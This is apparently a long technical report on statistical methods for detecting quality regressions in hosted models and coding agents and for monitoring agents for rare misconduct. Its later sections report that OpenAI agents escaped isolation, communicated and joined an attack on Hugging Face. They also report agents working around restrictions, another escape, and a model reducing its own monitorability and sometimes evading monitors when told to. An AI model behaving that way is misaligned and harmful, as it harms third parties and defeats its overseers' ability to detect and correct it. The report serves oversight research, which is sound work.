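The size of a change in behaviour doesn't establish whether the provider has altered the model either. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a coding service built on the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B. They compared nine settings that an honest provider might use, such as reasoning switched on or off, with altered versions of the model, including one whose refusals had been removed. Three of the honest settings moved the agent's behaviour further from the default (median distances of 4.6 to 13.5) than three of the altered versions did (1.7 to 3.1). When they widened the tolerance until every honest setting passed, the test caught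 none of those three altered versions.

Collecting more data raised the rate of false accusations, because a larger sample makes a harmless difference easier to detect. When honest services were compared with the default setting alone, the average rate rose from 23.7% with one batch of tasks to 37.0% with four. The proposed remedy is to list the permitted settings in advance and accuse the provider only if none of them fits the evidence. With the full set of tests, this cut the false accusation rate for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.6% to 1.4%. The result then shows whether the provider is serving the promised model, but that model can still do a customer's work badly under a permitted setting.

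A test for harm has to measure something the customer cares about, and that takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in an agent's success rate from 90% to 85% at the 5% significance level, an operator needs about 680 runs before the change and 680 after it, while a check with border inputs takes 15 one-token requests. It therefore makes sense to use the smaller test to decide when to run the larger one, as the log-probability study proposes. The operator should still measure quality on a regular schedule, because the smaller tests miss some changes.

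Tests for harm can miss a problem that appears only in some configurations. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained two small models on medical advice, some of it harmful, and measured how their answers to a fixed set of questions shifted. He first compared two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference, and he reports how large a shift the test could miss. One of the models reasons before it answers, and its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers grew steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A customer who tested this model with reasoning on and later switched reasoning off to save money would not have tested the configuration in use.

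### Changes that never reach the probe

A monitor can miss changes that affect only some requests. If a fault affects one request in ten, a check of 15 requests will include only one or two bad replies on average, too few to stand out. A provider may also try a new version on some customers or in some regions, and the monitor's account may not be included. A one-token probe can miss a setting that only shortens long answers.

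The largest gap is the harness, because the probe sends the letter "x" straight to the API and bypasses the harness. On three occasions in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of xAI's Grok with an altered system prompt. A probe of xAI's API would not have passed through that prompt. Similarly, an update to a company's coding agent could halve the agent's success rate while every probe of the underlying model returned normal results.

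Sending the probe through the harness would cover these changes, but the most sensitive methods may then stop working. Border inputs need exactly the same prompt every time, and a harness that inserts the date or the contents of a folder keeps changing it. The operator would have to hold those parts constant or use complete tasks, whose results vary from run to run. A direct probe still helps narrow the search for a cause. If an agent's results get worse while the probe shows no change, the operator should check the harness, the tools and the users' tasks before concluding that the model has changed.

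## Claude's quality regressions and a daily test of a coding agent

Customers can usually only guess why a hosted model has changed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has twice published the causes after users complained that Claude had got worse. In 2025 its engineers found three faults in the systems that run the models. In 2026 they found three changes to the harness of Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's accounts give exact dates but few figures for how much worse the results became.

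### Three serving faults in 2025

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the first fault began on 5 August. About 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4, one of the Claude models, went to servers set up for a coming version that could take in much longer texts. On 29 August the company made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and this sent more requests to the wrong place. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. By then two other faults had started:

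| Fault | Began | Models affected | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix began on 4 September and reached the last platform by the 18th |
| Corrupted output, such as Thai characters in an English answer | 25 August | Opus 4 and 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 28 August for Opus, 2 September for Sonnet |
| Loss of the most probable token | 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus 3 |

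The third fault was the hardest to find. Before choosing each token, the software picks out the most probable candidates. It did this with a fast approximate method, which returned the wrong candidates for certain batch sizes and could drop the most probable one. A workaround written in December 2024 for a related error had been hiding the problem. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. The error then appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were running, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

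Users noticed the problems first and began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found it hard to distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the engineers did not immediately connect the increase with the load-balancing change.

Anthropic had been running benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. Its evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a bad token might not change the final score. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read, and each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It has since developed more sensitive ones, added a test for unexpected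 characters, and replaced the approximate selection of tokens with an exact one. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use.

### How a small share of traffic hides a large fault

A fault that affects only some requests has a smaller effect on the average over all requests. Suppose an agent normally completes 58% of its tasks, and a request sent to the wrong server is 30 percentage points more likely to fail. Anthropic did not publish the real figure. The overall success rate falls by 0.24 points (30 × 0.008) if 0.8% of traffic is affected, and by 4.8 points if 16% is affected.

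The number of test runs needed to detect the fault varies enormously. These figures give an 80% chance that a single batch of runs crosses a three-sigma limit:

| Runs sampled from | Fall in success rate | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic, 0.8% affected | 0.24 points | About 620,000 |
| All traffic, 16% affected | 4.8 points | About 1,600 |
| The faulty servers only | 30 points | About 40 |

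A provider knows which server handled each request, so it can chart each group of servers separately, as a factory would chart each head of a coil-winding machine. Customers don't have this information, and they may be on a platform where the fault is even rarer. The misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a server had handled one request in a conversation, it was likely to handle the next ones too. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message misrouted, and some were affected much more severely than others, which made the complaints contradictory. Stickiness also affects test design, because 50 tasks run in a single session may all reach the same server. With 0.8% of traffic affected, such a session would miss the fault 99% of the time.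 Running the tasks in 50 separate sessions would give a one-in-three chance of reaching a faulty server at least once, but a single affected task would hardly change the day's score.

### Three harness changes in 2026

In the second episode, the model API was unaffected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to these changes in Claude Code, which also affected two related products:

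| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Deletion of old reasoning from sessions left idle | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| An instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The first two overlapped for 12 days, and the third began six days after both were over. Because they affected different users at different times, the combined result looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Users again alerted the company, which began investigating in early March. At first it could not distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback, and neither internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. The one-token probes that researchers use to track hosted models would not have helped, because they bypass the harness.

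Each change went uncorrected for a different reason. The evaluations had detected the effect of the first one, showing that medium effort gave slightly worse results than high effort but with much shorter waits, and Anthropic judged this a good tradeoff. Users disagreed, but most stayed on the new default even after the company added notices explaining how to change it. A better alarm rule would not have prevented this mistake, because the company knew about the change and misjudged what its customers would accept.

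The second change contained a bug. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, so that resuming would be cheaper and faster. Instead it deleted reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent no longer had a record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repeated itself. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and the engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. A benchmark that runs each task in a new session without pauses would never trigger this bug, however many tasks it included.

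The third change was an instruction in the system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction at once. It doesn't report how many evaluations it ran or how large they were. With enough evaluations, one would show a drop by chance, although a drop on two models makes that less likely. Removing a line of text takes little effort, so it was sensible to act without waiting for more evidence.

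Outsiders could see the symptoms but had trouble identifying the cause. A member of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, to one user's detailed analysis and explained that one recent setting hid the model's reasoning from the screen without reducing it. Anthropic said the most helpful users were those who sent feedback from inside the product or posted examples that engineers could reproduce.

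The company now plans to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code. It will run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever the system prompt changes. It will also gradually release any change that might reduce the quality of results, which lets it compare users of the old and new versions in the same week.

### An independent daily test

The first episode led a company called Marginlab to build a public tracker, described in *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*. Every day the company runs Claude Code on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and publishes the pass rate. The benchmark has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Automated tests determine whether the agent's code passes. Marginlab uses the ordinary command-line program with no wrapper of its own, so the result reflects both the model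 and the harness, as a user's results would. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes Marginlab as saying it has no affiliation with any model provider.

In late January 2026 someone posted the tracker to Hacker News and pointed out a statistically significant drop of about four points over the past month, apparently from a baseline of 58% to 54% over 655 runs. In a copy of the discussion on frontpage, one of the creators of SWE-bench, the original benchmark, argued that much of the movement could be chance because the tracker ran only 50 tasks once each per day. He would have used 300 tasks and run the whole set five or ten times a day.

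Then an engineer on the Claude Code team responded to the report, writing that a harness fault had entered the product on 26 January and that the team had removed it on 28 January. This fault does not fit the tracker's result well. A four-point drop over 655 runs is about 26 extra failures. The fault was present for two or three of the daily tests, or 100 to 150 runs. To produce all 26 failures, it would have had to cut the pass rate on those days from 58% to somewhere between 32% and 41%. The engineer did not say how large the fault's effect was. It may have contributed to the decline, but it cannot explain any poor results from before 26 January.

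The team had tests for this kind of fault. The engineer said that harnesses are hard to evaluate because people use them for so many different tasks, and that improving one behaviour can make another worse. He said the team had since written evaluations to catch this particular fault.

### What 50 tasks a day can detect

If the agent's true pass rate is 58% and each run is independent, the standard deviation of one day's result is

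√(0.58 × 0.42 / 50) = 0.070,

or seven points. The three-sigma limits are therefore 37% and 79%. After a lasting drop of four points, the average day is still well inside them.

A CUSUM is much better suited to this problem. With an allowance k of 0.25 standard deviations and a limit h of 8, a two-sided CUSUM gives a false alarm about every 370 days, the same as the Shewhart chart. The average delays, in days, are:

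| Lasting drop in pass rate | Shewhart, three-sigma limits | CUSUM, k = 0.25, h = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 260 | 68 |
| 4 points | 130 | 24 |
| 10 points | 17 | 7 |
| 20 points | 2 | 3 to 4 |

Twenty-four days is still a long time for a product that changes every few days. The instruction to write less was in Claude Code for four days. If it lowered the pass rate by three points, a tracker with 50 tasks a day would have collected 200 runs before the instruction was removed, and the drop would have been less than one standard error. The CUSUM would have needed about 36 days on average to detect it.

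Marginlab uses a looser threshold than three sigma. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change must reach 13.8 points to be significant at the 5% level with 50 runs, 4.8 points with 350 and 2.3 points with 1,400. After a four-point drop, the agent would fall below the lower daily threshold on about 8% of days, up from 2.4% before it. A single bad day is therefore weak evidence of a drop, and the weekly and monthly figures are more useful.

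The tracker would need about 4,000 runs a day, 80 times as many as it has, to have an 80% chance that a three-point drop crosses the three-sigma limit on the first day. Its developer has estimated that 50 runs would cost $100 to $150 at API prices, so 4,000 would cost $8,000 to $12,000 a day. The SWE-bench author proposed a design with 1,500 to 3,000 runs a day. Its three-sigma limits would be 3.8 points on either side of the baseline at 1,500 runs and 2.7 points at 3,000.

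Some faults show up sooner in measurements other than the pass rate. Marginlab also records tokens, cost, running time and tool calls. When Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort in March, the change should have shortened the reasoning on most tasks but turned only a few from pass to fail. If token counts vary by 30% between runs of the same task, the average over 50 tasks varies by about 4%. A 20% reduction would therefore be obvious on the first day and a reason to check quality.

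### Was the January drop real?

With 655 runs and a baseline of exactly 58%, the standard error is 1.9 points, so a four-point drop has a z-score of about 2.1. A stable agent would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about one time in 26. Three things complicate that figure.

The baseline is itself an estimate. One commenter on frontpage objected that the tracker seemed to treat only the new result as uncertain when comparing it with the baseline. If the baseline also came from 655 runs, the standard error of the difference would be 2.7 points and the z-score only about 1.5. Another commenter asked why the graph began on 8 January, since an unusually good start would make later results look like a decline. Someone replied that this was probably when Marginlab began collecting data. That is likely, but the baseline could still be too high by chance, even if nobody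 chose the start date for its good results.

The tracker tests daily, weekly and monthly results against separate thresholds and updates them every day, and this repeated testing further raises the chance of a false alarm. People are also more likely to share a tracker's page when it shows a drop, so the month that readers of that discussion saw was not randomly chosen.

Repeated tasks can strengthen or weaken the evidence. The simple formula treats all 655 runs as independent draws from one pool. If the tracker repeats the same tasks and the baseline used them too, differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out, and the formula overstates the noise. If the baseline came from other tasks, those differences remain, and the formula understates the noise. Tasks can also be related, as when several concern the same program. Anthropic has found that on popular evaluations, standard errors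 that allow for related questions can be more than three times as large as the simple ones. A standard error three times as large would reduce the z-score from 2.1 to 0.7.

The drop was worth investigating, but the evidence that it was lasting is weak. A tracker can reduce the uncertainty by estimating ordinary variation from several weeks of its own daily results instead of from the formula. That estimate would include variation from anything that affects a whole day's runs, such as busy servers, but it is reliable only if the provider left the agent unchanged in those weeks.

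### What paired tasks save

Suppose that a set of 50 tasks contains 20 easy ones, which the agent solves 95% of the time, 20 hard ones (20%) and ten in between (60%). The expected pass rate is 58%, as before. If the operator draws new tasks every day, the result has a standard deviation of seven points, partly because some days bring more hard tasks than others. If the operator uses the same 50 tasks every day, only the run-to-run variation is left, and the standard deviation is

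√(20 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 2.6 tasks,

or 5.1 points. The three-sigma limits narrow to 43% and 73%, and the CUSUM detects a four-point drop after about 15 days instead of 24. The saving is larger when more of the tasks are very easy or very hard for the agent, because their results hardly vary.

The same idea helps to compare two versions directly. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 tasks once with the old harness, which passes 580, and once with the new one, which passes 540. If the two groups of results came from different tasks, the z-score for the difference would be 1.8. But the tasks are the same, so the provider can compare them one by one:

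| | New harness passes | New harness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old harness passes | 430 | 150 |
| Old harness fails | 110 | 310 |

The 740 tasks with the same result on both versions don't show which is better. Of the other 260, the old harness did better on 150 and the new one on 110. If the versions were equally good, we would expect each to do better on about half of the 260, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √260, or about 16.1. The observed difference is 40, so the z-score is 40/16.1, or about 2.5.

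The instruction to write less may have caused a three-point drop. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size at the 5% level, a paired test needs about 2,300 runs of each version, and an unpaired test needs about 4,300. Either is expensive for an outsider but reasonable for a company about to change the system prompt for all its users. The company can also run the test before the release, so that no users get the worse version while it collects the evidence.

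Pairing works best when the two versions run at the same time, because a busy server then affects both. Marginlab cannot make this comparison with a single daily series. According to the statement quoted by Feedbagel, Marginlab always uses the latest release of Claude Code and the best available model, so it needs a new baseline whenever the model changes. A second series with an older release of Claude Code and the same model would help locate a fault. If the pass rate fell only with the new release, the harness would be the likely cause. If it fell with both, the likely cause would be the model, the servers or the test itself. Some users have done something similar by returning to an older release when they thought a new one was worse.

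Pairing does not remove the agent's own randomness, and running each task more often only partly substitutes for adding tasks. Running 50 tasks 30 times each gives 1,500 results, as many as running 300 tasks five times. But if a fault affects one kind of task that makes up 2% of users' work, a random set of 50 tasks has a 36% chance of including none of that kind, and repeating them would not help. A random set of 300 would almost certainly include some.

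### Defective tasks

A benchmark task cannot show a decline in the agent if its tests reject correct solutions, because the agent fails it however well it works. Suppose ten of the 50 tasks are defective in this way. An overall pass rate of 58% then means that the agent passes 72.5% of the other 40. If that rate falls by five points, the overall rate falls by only four. With limits based on the simple formula, the tracker needs about 2,250 runs to detect this decline in one batch, compared with 1,200 if the operator removes the defective tasks first.

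Part of that loss comes from the formula, which treats tasks that always fail as if they added noise. An operator who kept the defective tasks but measured the actual day-to-day variation would need about 1,500 runs, and a fifth of them would be wasted.

Tasks that the agent always passes are just as uninformative. Contamination can cause this, when the tasks or their solutions were in the model's training data. A model that remembers a solution may keep passing after its ability to solve new problems has declined. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the older benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-Bench Pro instead. Marginlab tried to avoid contamination when choosing its tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. A task whose tests pass or fail at random does more harm than one the agent always passes or always fails, because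 it adds as much noise as possible and its results don't depend on the agent's quality.

The remedy is to keep tasks that have reliable tests and that the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails, and then to measure a new baseline on them. If the operator instead keeps the tasks that the agent passed in a trial and uses that trial as the baseline, some of those passes will have been luck, so the pass rate will fall afterwards even if the agent has not changed.

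### Failed runs and the test's own computers

The SWE-bench author listed overloaded servers among the causes of random variation in the tracker's results. Others replied that if busy servers make Claude worse, users experience this too, so the tracker should measure it. One of them suggested treating two cases differently. If the provider silently sends a request to a server that gives poorer answers, quality has dropped. If it returns an error because it is overloaded, the user can try again later, so counting the run as a wrong answer would be misleading.

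Another tracker, *Did They Nerf Claude?*, gives Claude models 50 difficult science questions twice a day through Claude Code. Its operator has removed 27 sets of results from the record. Six came from early tests that used 200 questions, and 21 were incomplete because the operator had reached a usage limit or part of the service had failed. Leaving them in could have produced false drops. But long and difficult tasks are probably more likely to hit a limit, so discarding only the unfinished runs within a set would leave too many easy tasks and raise the pass rate. A tracker can avoid both errors by publishing the number of unfinished runs alongside the pass rate.

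The tester's own computer can also affect the score. A coding agent installs software and runs programs, so it may run out of time or memory on a slow machine. Anthropic writes that two agents with different resources and time limits "aren't taking the same test". If the tester moves the test to a cheaper machine, the score could therefore fall even though users experience no decline. To check for this, the tester can run an open-weight model on the same tasks and the same machine, with the weights and harness fixed. If that model's pass rate falls too, the test is probably at fault.

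## Monitoring coding agents for rare misconduct

A tracker that runs 50 tasks a day can measure a coding agent's pass rate, but it will almost never detect behaviour that occurs once in a million runs. To find rare misconduct, a company has to examine the agents' real work. OpenAI does this with the coding agents its own staff use, as Tarre reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). The monitor, OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the whole record of a run within 30 minutes of its end, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls. It gave anything suspicious a category and a severity, and staff then investigated.

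The monitor examined tens of millions of runs in five months. No real run reached the highest severity level, which covers behaviour such as scheming, where an agent covertly pursues its own aims. About 1,000 runs triggered moderate alerts, many of them in tests where staff tried to provoke misconduct. OpenAI concluded that its agents could be too willing to work around restrictions to finish a task, but it found no sign of motives beyond the task.

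### What the two counts can show

Suppose the monitor examined 10 million runs, the low end of "tens of millions". If each run independently has a chance p of serious misconduct, the chance of no cases in n runs is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np).

This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so with 95% confidence the rate is no higher than about 3/n, or 3 in 10 million.

That bound holds only if the monitor misses nothing. If the monitor flags a share s of real cases (its sensitivity), the bound becomes 3/(ns). The rate could then be as high as 6 in 10 million at 50% sensitivity, or 30 in 10 million at 10%. If the monitor cannot detect some kind of misconduct at all, the absence of alerts puts no limit on how often it happens.

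The bound is also an average over the five months. If a new model had arrived in the final month and accounted for 2 million of the runs, the bound for that model alone would be 15 in 10 million.

The 1,000 moderate alerts are even harder to interpret. They could all be false alarms, since a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce 1,000 alerts from 10 million harmless runs. Or they could all be real, and if the monitor caught only a tenth of all cases, there would have been 10,000 cases in total. Investigating the alerts separates real misconduct from tests and false alarms, but it cannot reveal cases that triggered no alert.

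Based on the count, the false-positive rate for moderate alerts was at most about 1 in 10,000. This is impressively low, but a monitor that flags only blatant misconduct could achieve it too.

### Estimating what the monitor misses

OpenAI cannot yet confidently measure how many incidents its monitor misses in real traffic, according to Tarre. The monitor did flag every incident that employees reported separately, which is some evidence of its sensitivity. Researchers used a similar overlap between two lists to estimate how many RotaShield cases VAERS had missed. If employees had reported ten incidents and the monitor had flagged all ten, its sensitivity would be at least 74% with 95% confidence. But employees mostly notice conspicuous incidents, which are probably the easiest for a monitor to catch, so this method is likely to overestimate sensitivity.

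Staff can also plant cases of misconduct to test the monitor. If it catches all 59 of 59 planted cases, they can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of misconduct of that kind. OpenAI's monitor had a perfect score in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, though the company acknowledged that the test was easier than real use. Planted cases also cover only the misconduct that someone has thought of.

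A third method is to check a random sample of what the monitor let through. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the expanded system OpenAI announced in October 2026. Its first stage uses activation probes, which are small classifiers that look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. A random 5% of the activity that passes this stage still goes to the second stage, where a language model reviews it. If the reviewer finds two cases in that sample, the probes probably missed about 40 in total. If it finds none, we can be 95% confident that the probes missed fewer than 60. Neither figure includes cases the reviewer also misses.

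The probes do not run on internal coding traffic, so this check does not measure what the monitor misses there. People could read random unflagged runs instead, but if one run in a million contains misconduct, a sample of 10,000 has only a 1% chance of including such a run. Planted cases are more practical for very rare misconduct.

A monitor also cannot detect anything in runs that never reach it. In March OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic was outside its monitoring system. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, later estimated that only 75% to 94% of traffic from internal agents running on models of GPT-5.5's level or above qualified for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The two figures cover different sets of runs, so they don't contradict each other. METR's estimate describes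 the system on and before 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. By November the company was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

The zero-event bound applies only to monitored runs. If 10 million monitored runs were 75% of the total, the 3.3 million unmonitored runs could contain any number of cases.

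### Charting the runs between incidents

Once staff have confirmed some incidents, they can chart them to see whether misconduct is becoming more common. This is better than charting raw alerts, which include false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 alerts are real and misconduct doubles, the number of alerts rises by only 10%.

Suppose there were 100 confirmed incidents in 10 million runs over five months, or about two incidents every three days at 67,000 runs a day. Most days would have one incident or none, so a chart of daily counts would show little. A rare-event chart instead plots the number of runs between consecutive incidents, which averages 100,000 here. It is often called a g chart because such gaps follow the geometric distribution.

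The gaps vary so much that their standard deviation is about equal to their mean, and a lower limit three standard deviations below the mean would be negative. The analyst therefore sets the limit from the probability of a short gap. If incidents occur independently at rate p, the chance of a gap of g runs or fewer is

1 − (1 − p)^g,

or roughly gp when the gap is short. For one false alarm every 370 incidents, the limit has to be about 270 runs. If the rate of misconduct then doubles, a gap that short still occurs only once in about 185 incidents, so the chart takes more than four months on average to signal.

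A CUSUM that adds up evidence from successive gaps is much faster. To detect a doubling, it adds ln 2, or 0.69, for each incident and subtracts 1 for every 100,000 runs, but the sum never falls below zero. The earlier example of a doctor's yearly deaths used the same score. An incident 20,000 runs after the last one raises the sum by a net 0.49, while one after 100,000 runs lowers it by a net 0.31. With a threshold of 4.55, false alarms come about 18 months apart, as they do with the single-gap chart, but the CUSUM detects a doubling after about 20 incidents, or 15 days.

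Unusually long gaps between incidents also deserve attention. If nothing has changed, only 0.27% of gaps will last 590,000 runs (about nine days) or more. A gap that long may mean that the agents are behaving better or that the monitor has stopped detecting misconduct.

Neither chart works for the highest severity level, because without past incidents there is no average gap to compare against. The first incident at that level should trigger an investigation, but by then the harm may already have happened.

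### Stopping one run or detecting a changed rate

Preventing harm requires an alarm on a single run while it is still in progress, which is a different problem from detecting a change in the rate of misconduct. If misconduct rises from one run in 100,000 to one in 50,000, no individual run looks any different. An alarm on one run can also be correct when the overall rate is stable. A run-level alarm is set to limit the share of harmless runs it interrupts, whereas a rate-level alarm is set to limit how often it signals when the rate has not changed.

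Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested a simple run-level alarm in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. A second model, the verifier, scores the output at each step, and the alarm sounds the first time the score falls below a threshold. They chose the threshold using past runs that people or another model had labelled safe or unsafe. A safe run counts as a false alarm if its score ever falls below the threshold, so the limit on false alarms applies to the whole run, however many steps it has.

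*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole sequence of scores. At each step, it estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. Because this ratio is an estimate, the threshold is set using a separate set of successful runs. An exact ratio would be an e-value and would need no calibrated threshold. Across six datasets and three agents, the method controlled false alarms better and caught more failures than thresholds on the raw scores. On one dataset, stopping unpromising runs early preserved up to 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

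The two papers differ on which method is faster. Sadhuka and colleagues found that their method ended failing runs earlier than a simple threshold did, but Schirmer and colleagues found that the threshold gave earlier alarms. On mathematics problems, the threshold flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, while the sequential tests caught more of them but later. Part of this difference in timing could arise because the delay is averaged only over detected failures, so a method that also catches the difficult cases will have a longer average delay. This doesn't explain the results on FineHarm, a set of harmful conversations, where the simple threshold caught more cases and caught them earlier.

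The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of method. The alarms caught nearly all harmful outputs when they used a verifier trained for FineHarm, but fewer than 80% when they used a general safety model on another set of conversations. Replacing the mathematics verifier with the model's own token probabilities, which require almost no extra computation, reduced detection from over 90% to about 50% at a false-alarm limit of 30%.

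False-alarm limits like these are far too loose for rare misconduct. At 5%, 10 million harmless runs would produce up to 500,000 alarms. A tighter limit needs much more calibration data. To guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most α with 95% confidence, the operator needs at least m independent harmless runs, where

(1 − α)^m ≤ 0.05.

The zero-event bound applies here too. At 95% confidence, an upper limit of 5% on the misconduct rate requires 59 runs with no misconduct, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000.

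*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that a monitor can look good on average and still fail when false alarms are strictly limited. One test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. A monitor of the model's internal activity had an area under the curve of 0.922, so it usually scored unsafe attempts higher than safe ones. But with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Other monitors in the same test were set for 10% false alarms but produced 19% to 20%. On two other datasets, monitors that combined internal activity with visible text caught 64% and 72% of such cases at the 5% setting.

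The chance of a false alarm also grows with each check in a task, as it does when an inspector repeats a test every day. Ten independent checks, each with a 5% false alarm rate, give a harmless task a 40% chance of an alarm, so Gao calibrates the alarm on the highest score for the whole task.

### Agents that communicate

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Nine of 30 randomly sampled runs had received assignments that traced back to a single agent.

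Treating those 700 agents as 700 independent cases would greatly exaggerate the evidence about how often an agent misbehaves. If any two of n agents have a correlation of ρ in their behaviour, they provide about as much information about the average rate as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent agents. With 1,200 agents and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about ten.

The same problem weakens the zero-event bound. Suppose 10 million runs consisted of 10,000 groups of 1,000 agents that could communicate within their group. If no group misbehaved, the bound would be 3 in 10,000 per group, and one group's failure could involve hundreds of agents.

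A rate chart can still give an alarm when incidents are dependent. In the CUSUM example, seven incidents in quick succession would be enough. But the alarm could mean that one incident had spread through a group of agents rather than that every agent had become more likely to misbehave. A monitor that reads each run separately may also miss the connection between runs, because one agent's share of a joint project can look harmless. Monitoring therefore has to cover groups of agents as well as single runs.

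Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's misconduct monitors were not active in the evaluations where the July incident began, so no alarm rule could have helped at the start. The company later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour through its expanded monitoring system, which gave an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. Nobody has published an independent check of this result. Like the retrospective tests on Bristol and Shipman, it benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI had strengthened the system after learning what happened. Better evidence comes from a real case in September, when the monitors detected another escape within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

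The average run length after a change is the wrong measure of success for an event this serious, because a chart that needs seven incidents, or even two, cannot prevent the first. It is safer to monitor an earlier step that should never occur. Isolated agents should exchange no messages, so the first message on 8 July was already a reason to investigate, three days before the attack began on 11 July. Some agents work for many hours, so a review after the run has ended may come too late. OpenAI now reviews internal coding agents at the end of each turn, and NDTV Profit reports that the company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

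### When the reasoning becomes harder to monitor

OpenAI defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. An agent that writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without writing it down. A less monitorable model lowers the monitor's sensitivity even if the monitor stays the same.

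In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* said that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

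The same overview reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misconduct as Sol. The obvious interpretation is that Astra misbehaves half as often. But leaving aside false positives, the number of flags is

runs × rate of misconduct × sensitivity,

so a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 40% would also halve the flags with no change in behaviour. It is as if a factory had changed its machine and its measuring gauge on the same day.

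Astra also did better in OpenAI's alignment evaluations at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Most of the evidence of evasion came from tests that told the model to evade. Most of the halving in flags may therefore reflect better behaviour, but the flag count alone cannot show how much of it does.

Planted cases could help separate the two effects. Suppose staff instruct each model to misbehave in 200 tasks, and the monitor catches 180 of Sol's attempts and 120 of Astra's. If Sol had 100 flags in ordinary work and Astra had 50, dividing by the catch rates would give 100/0.9 = 111 incidents for Sol and 50/0.6 = 83 for Astra. Misconduct would have fallen by a quarter instead of a half. The correction assumes a model instructed to misbehave is as easy to catch as one that does so unprompted, which may not be true.

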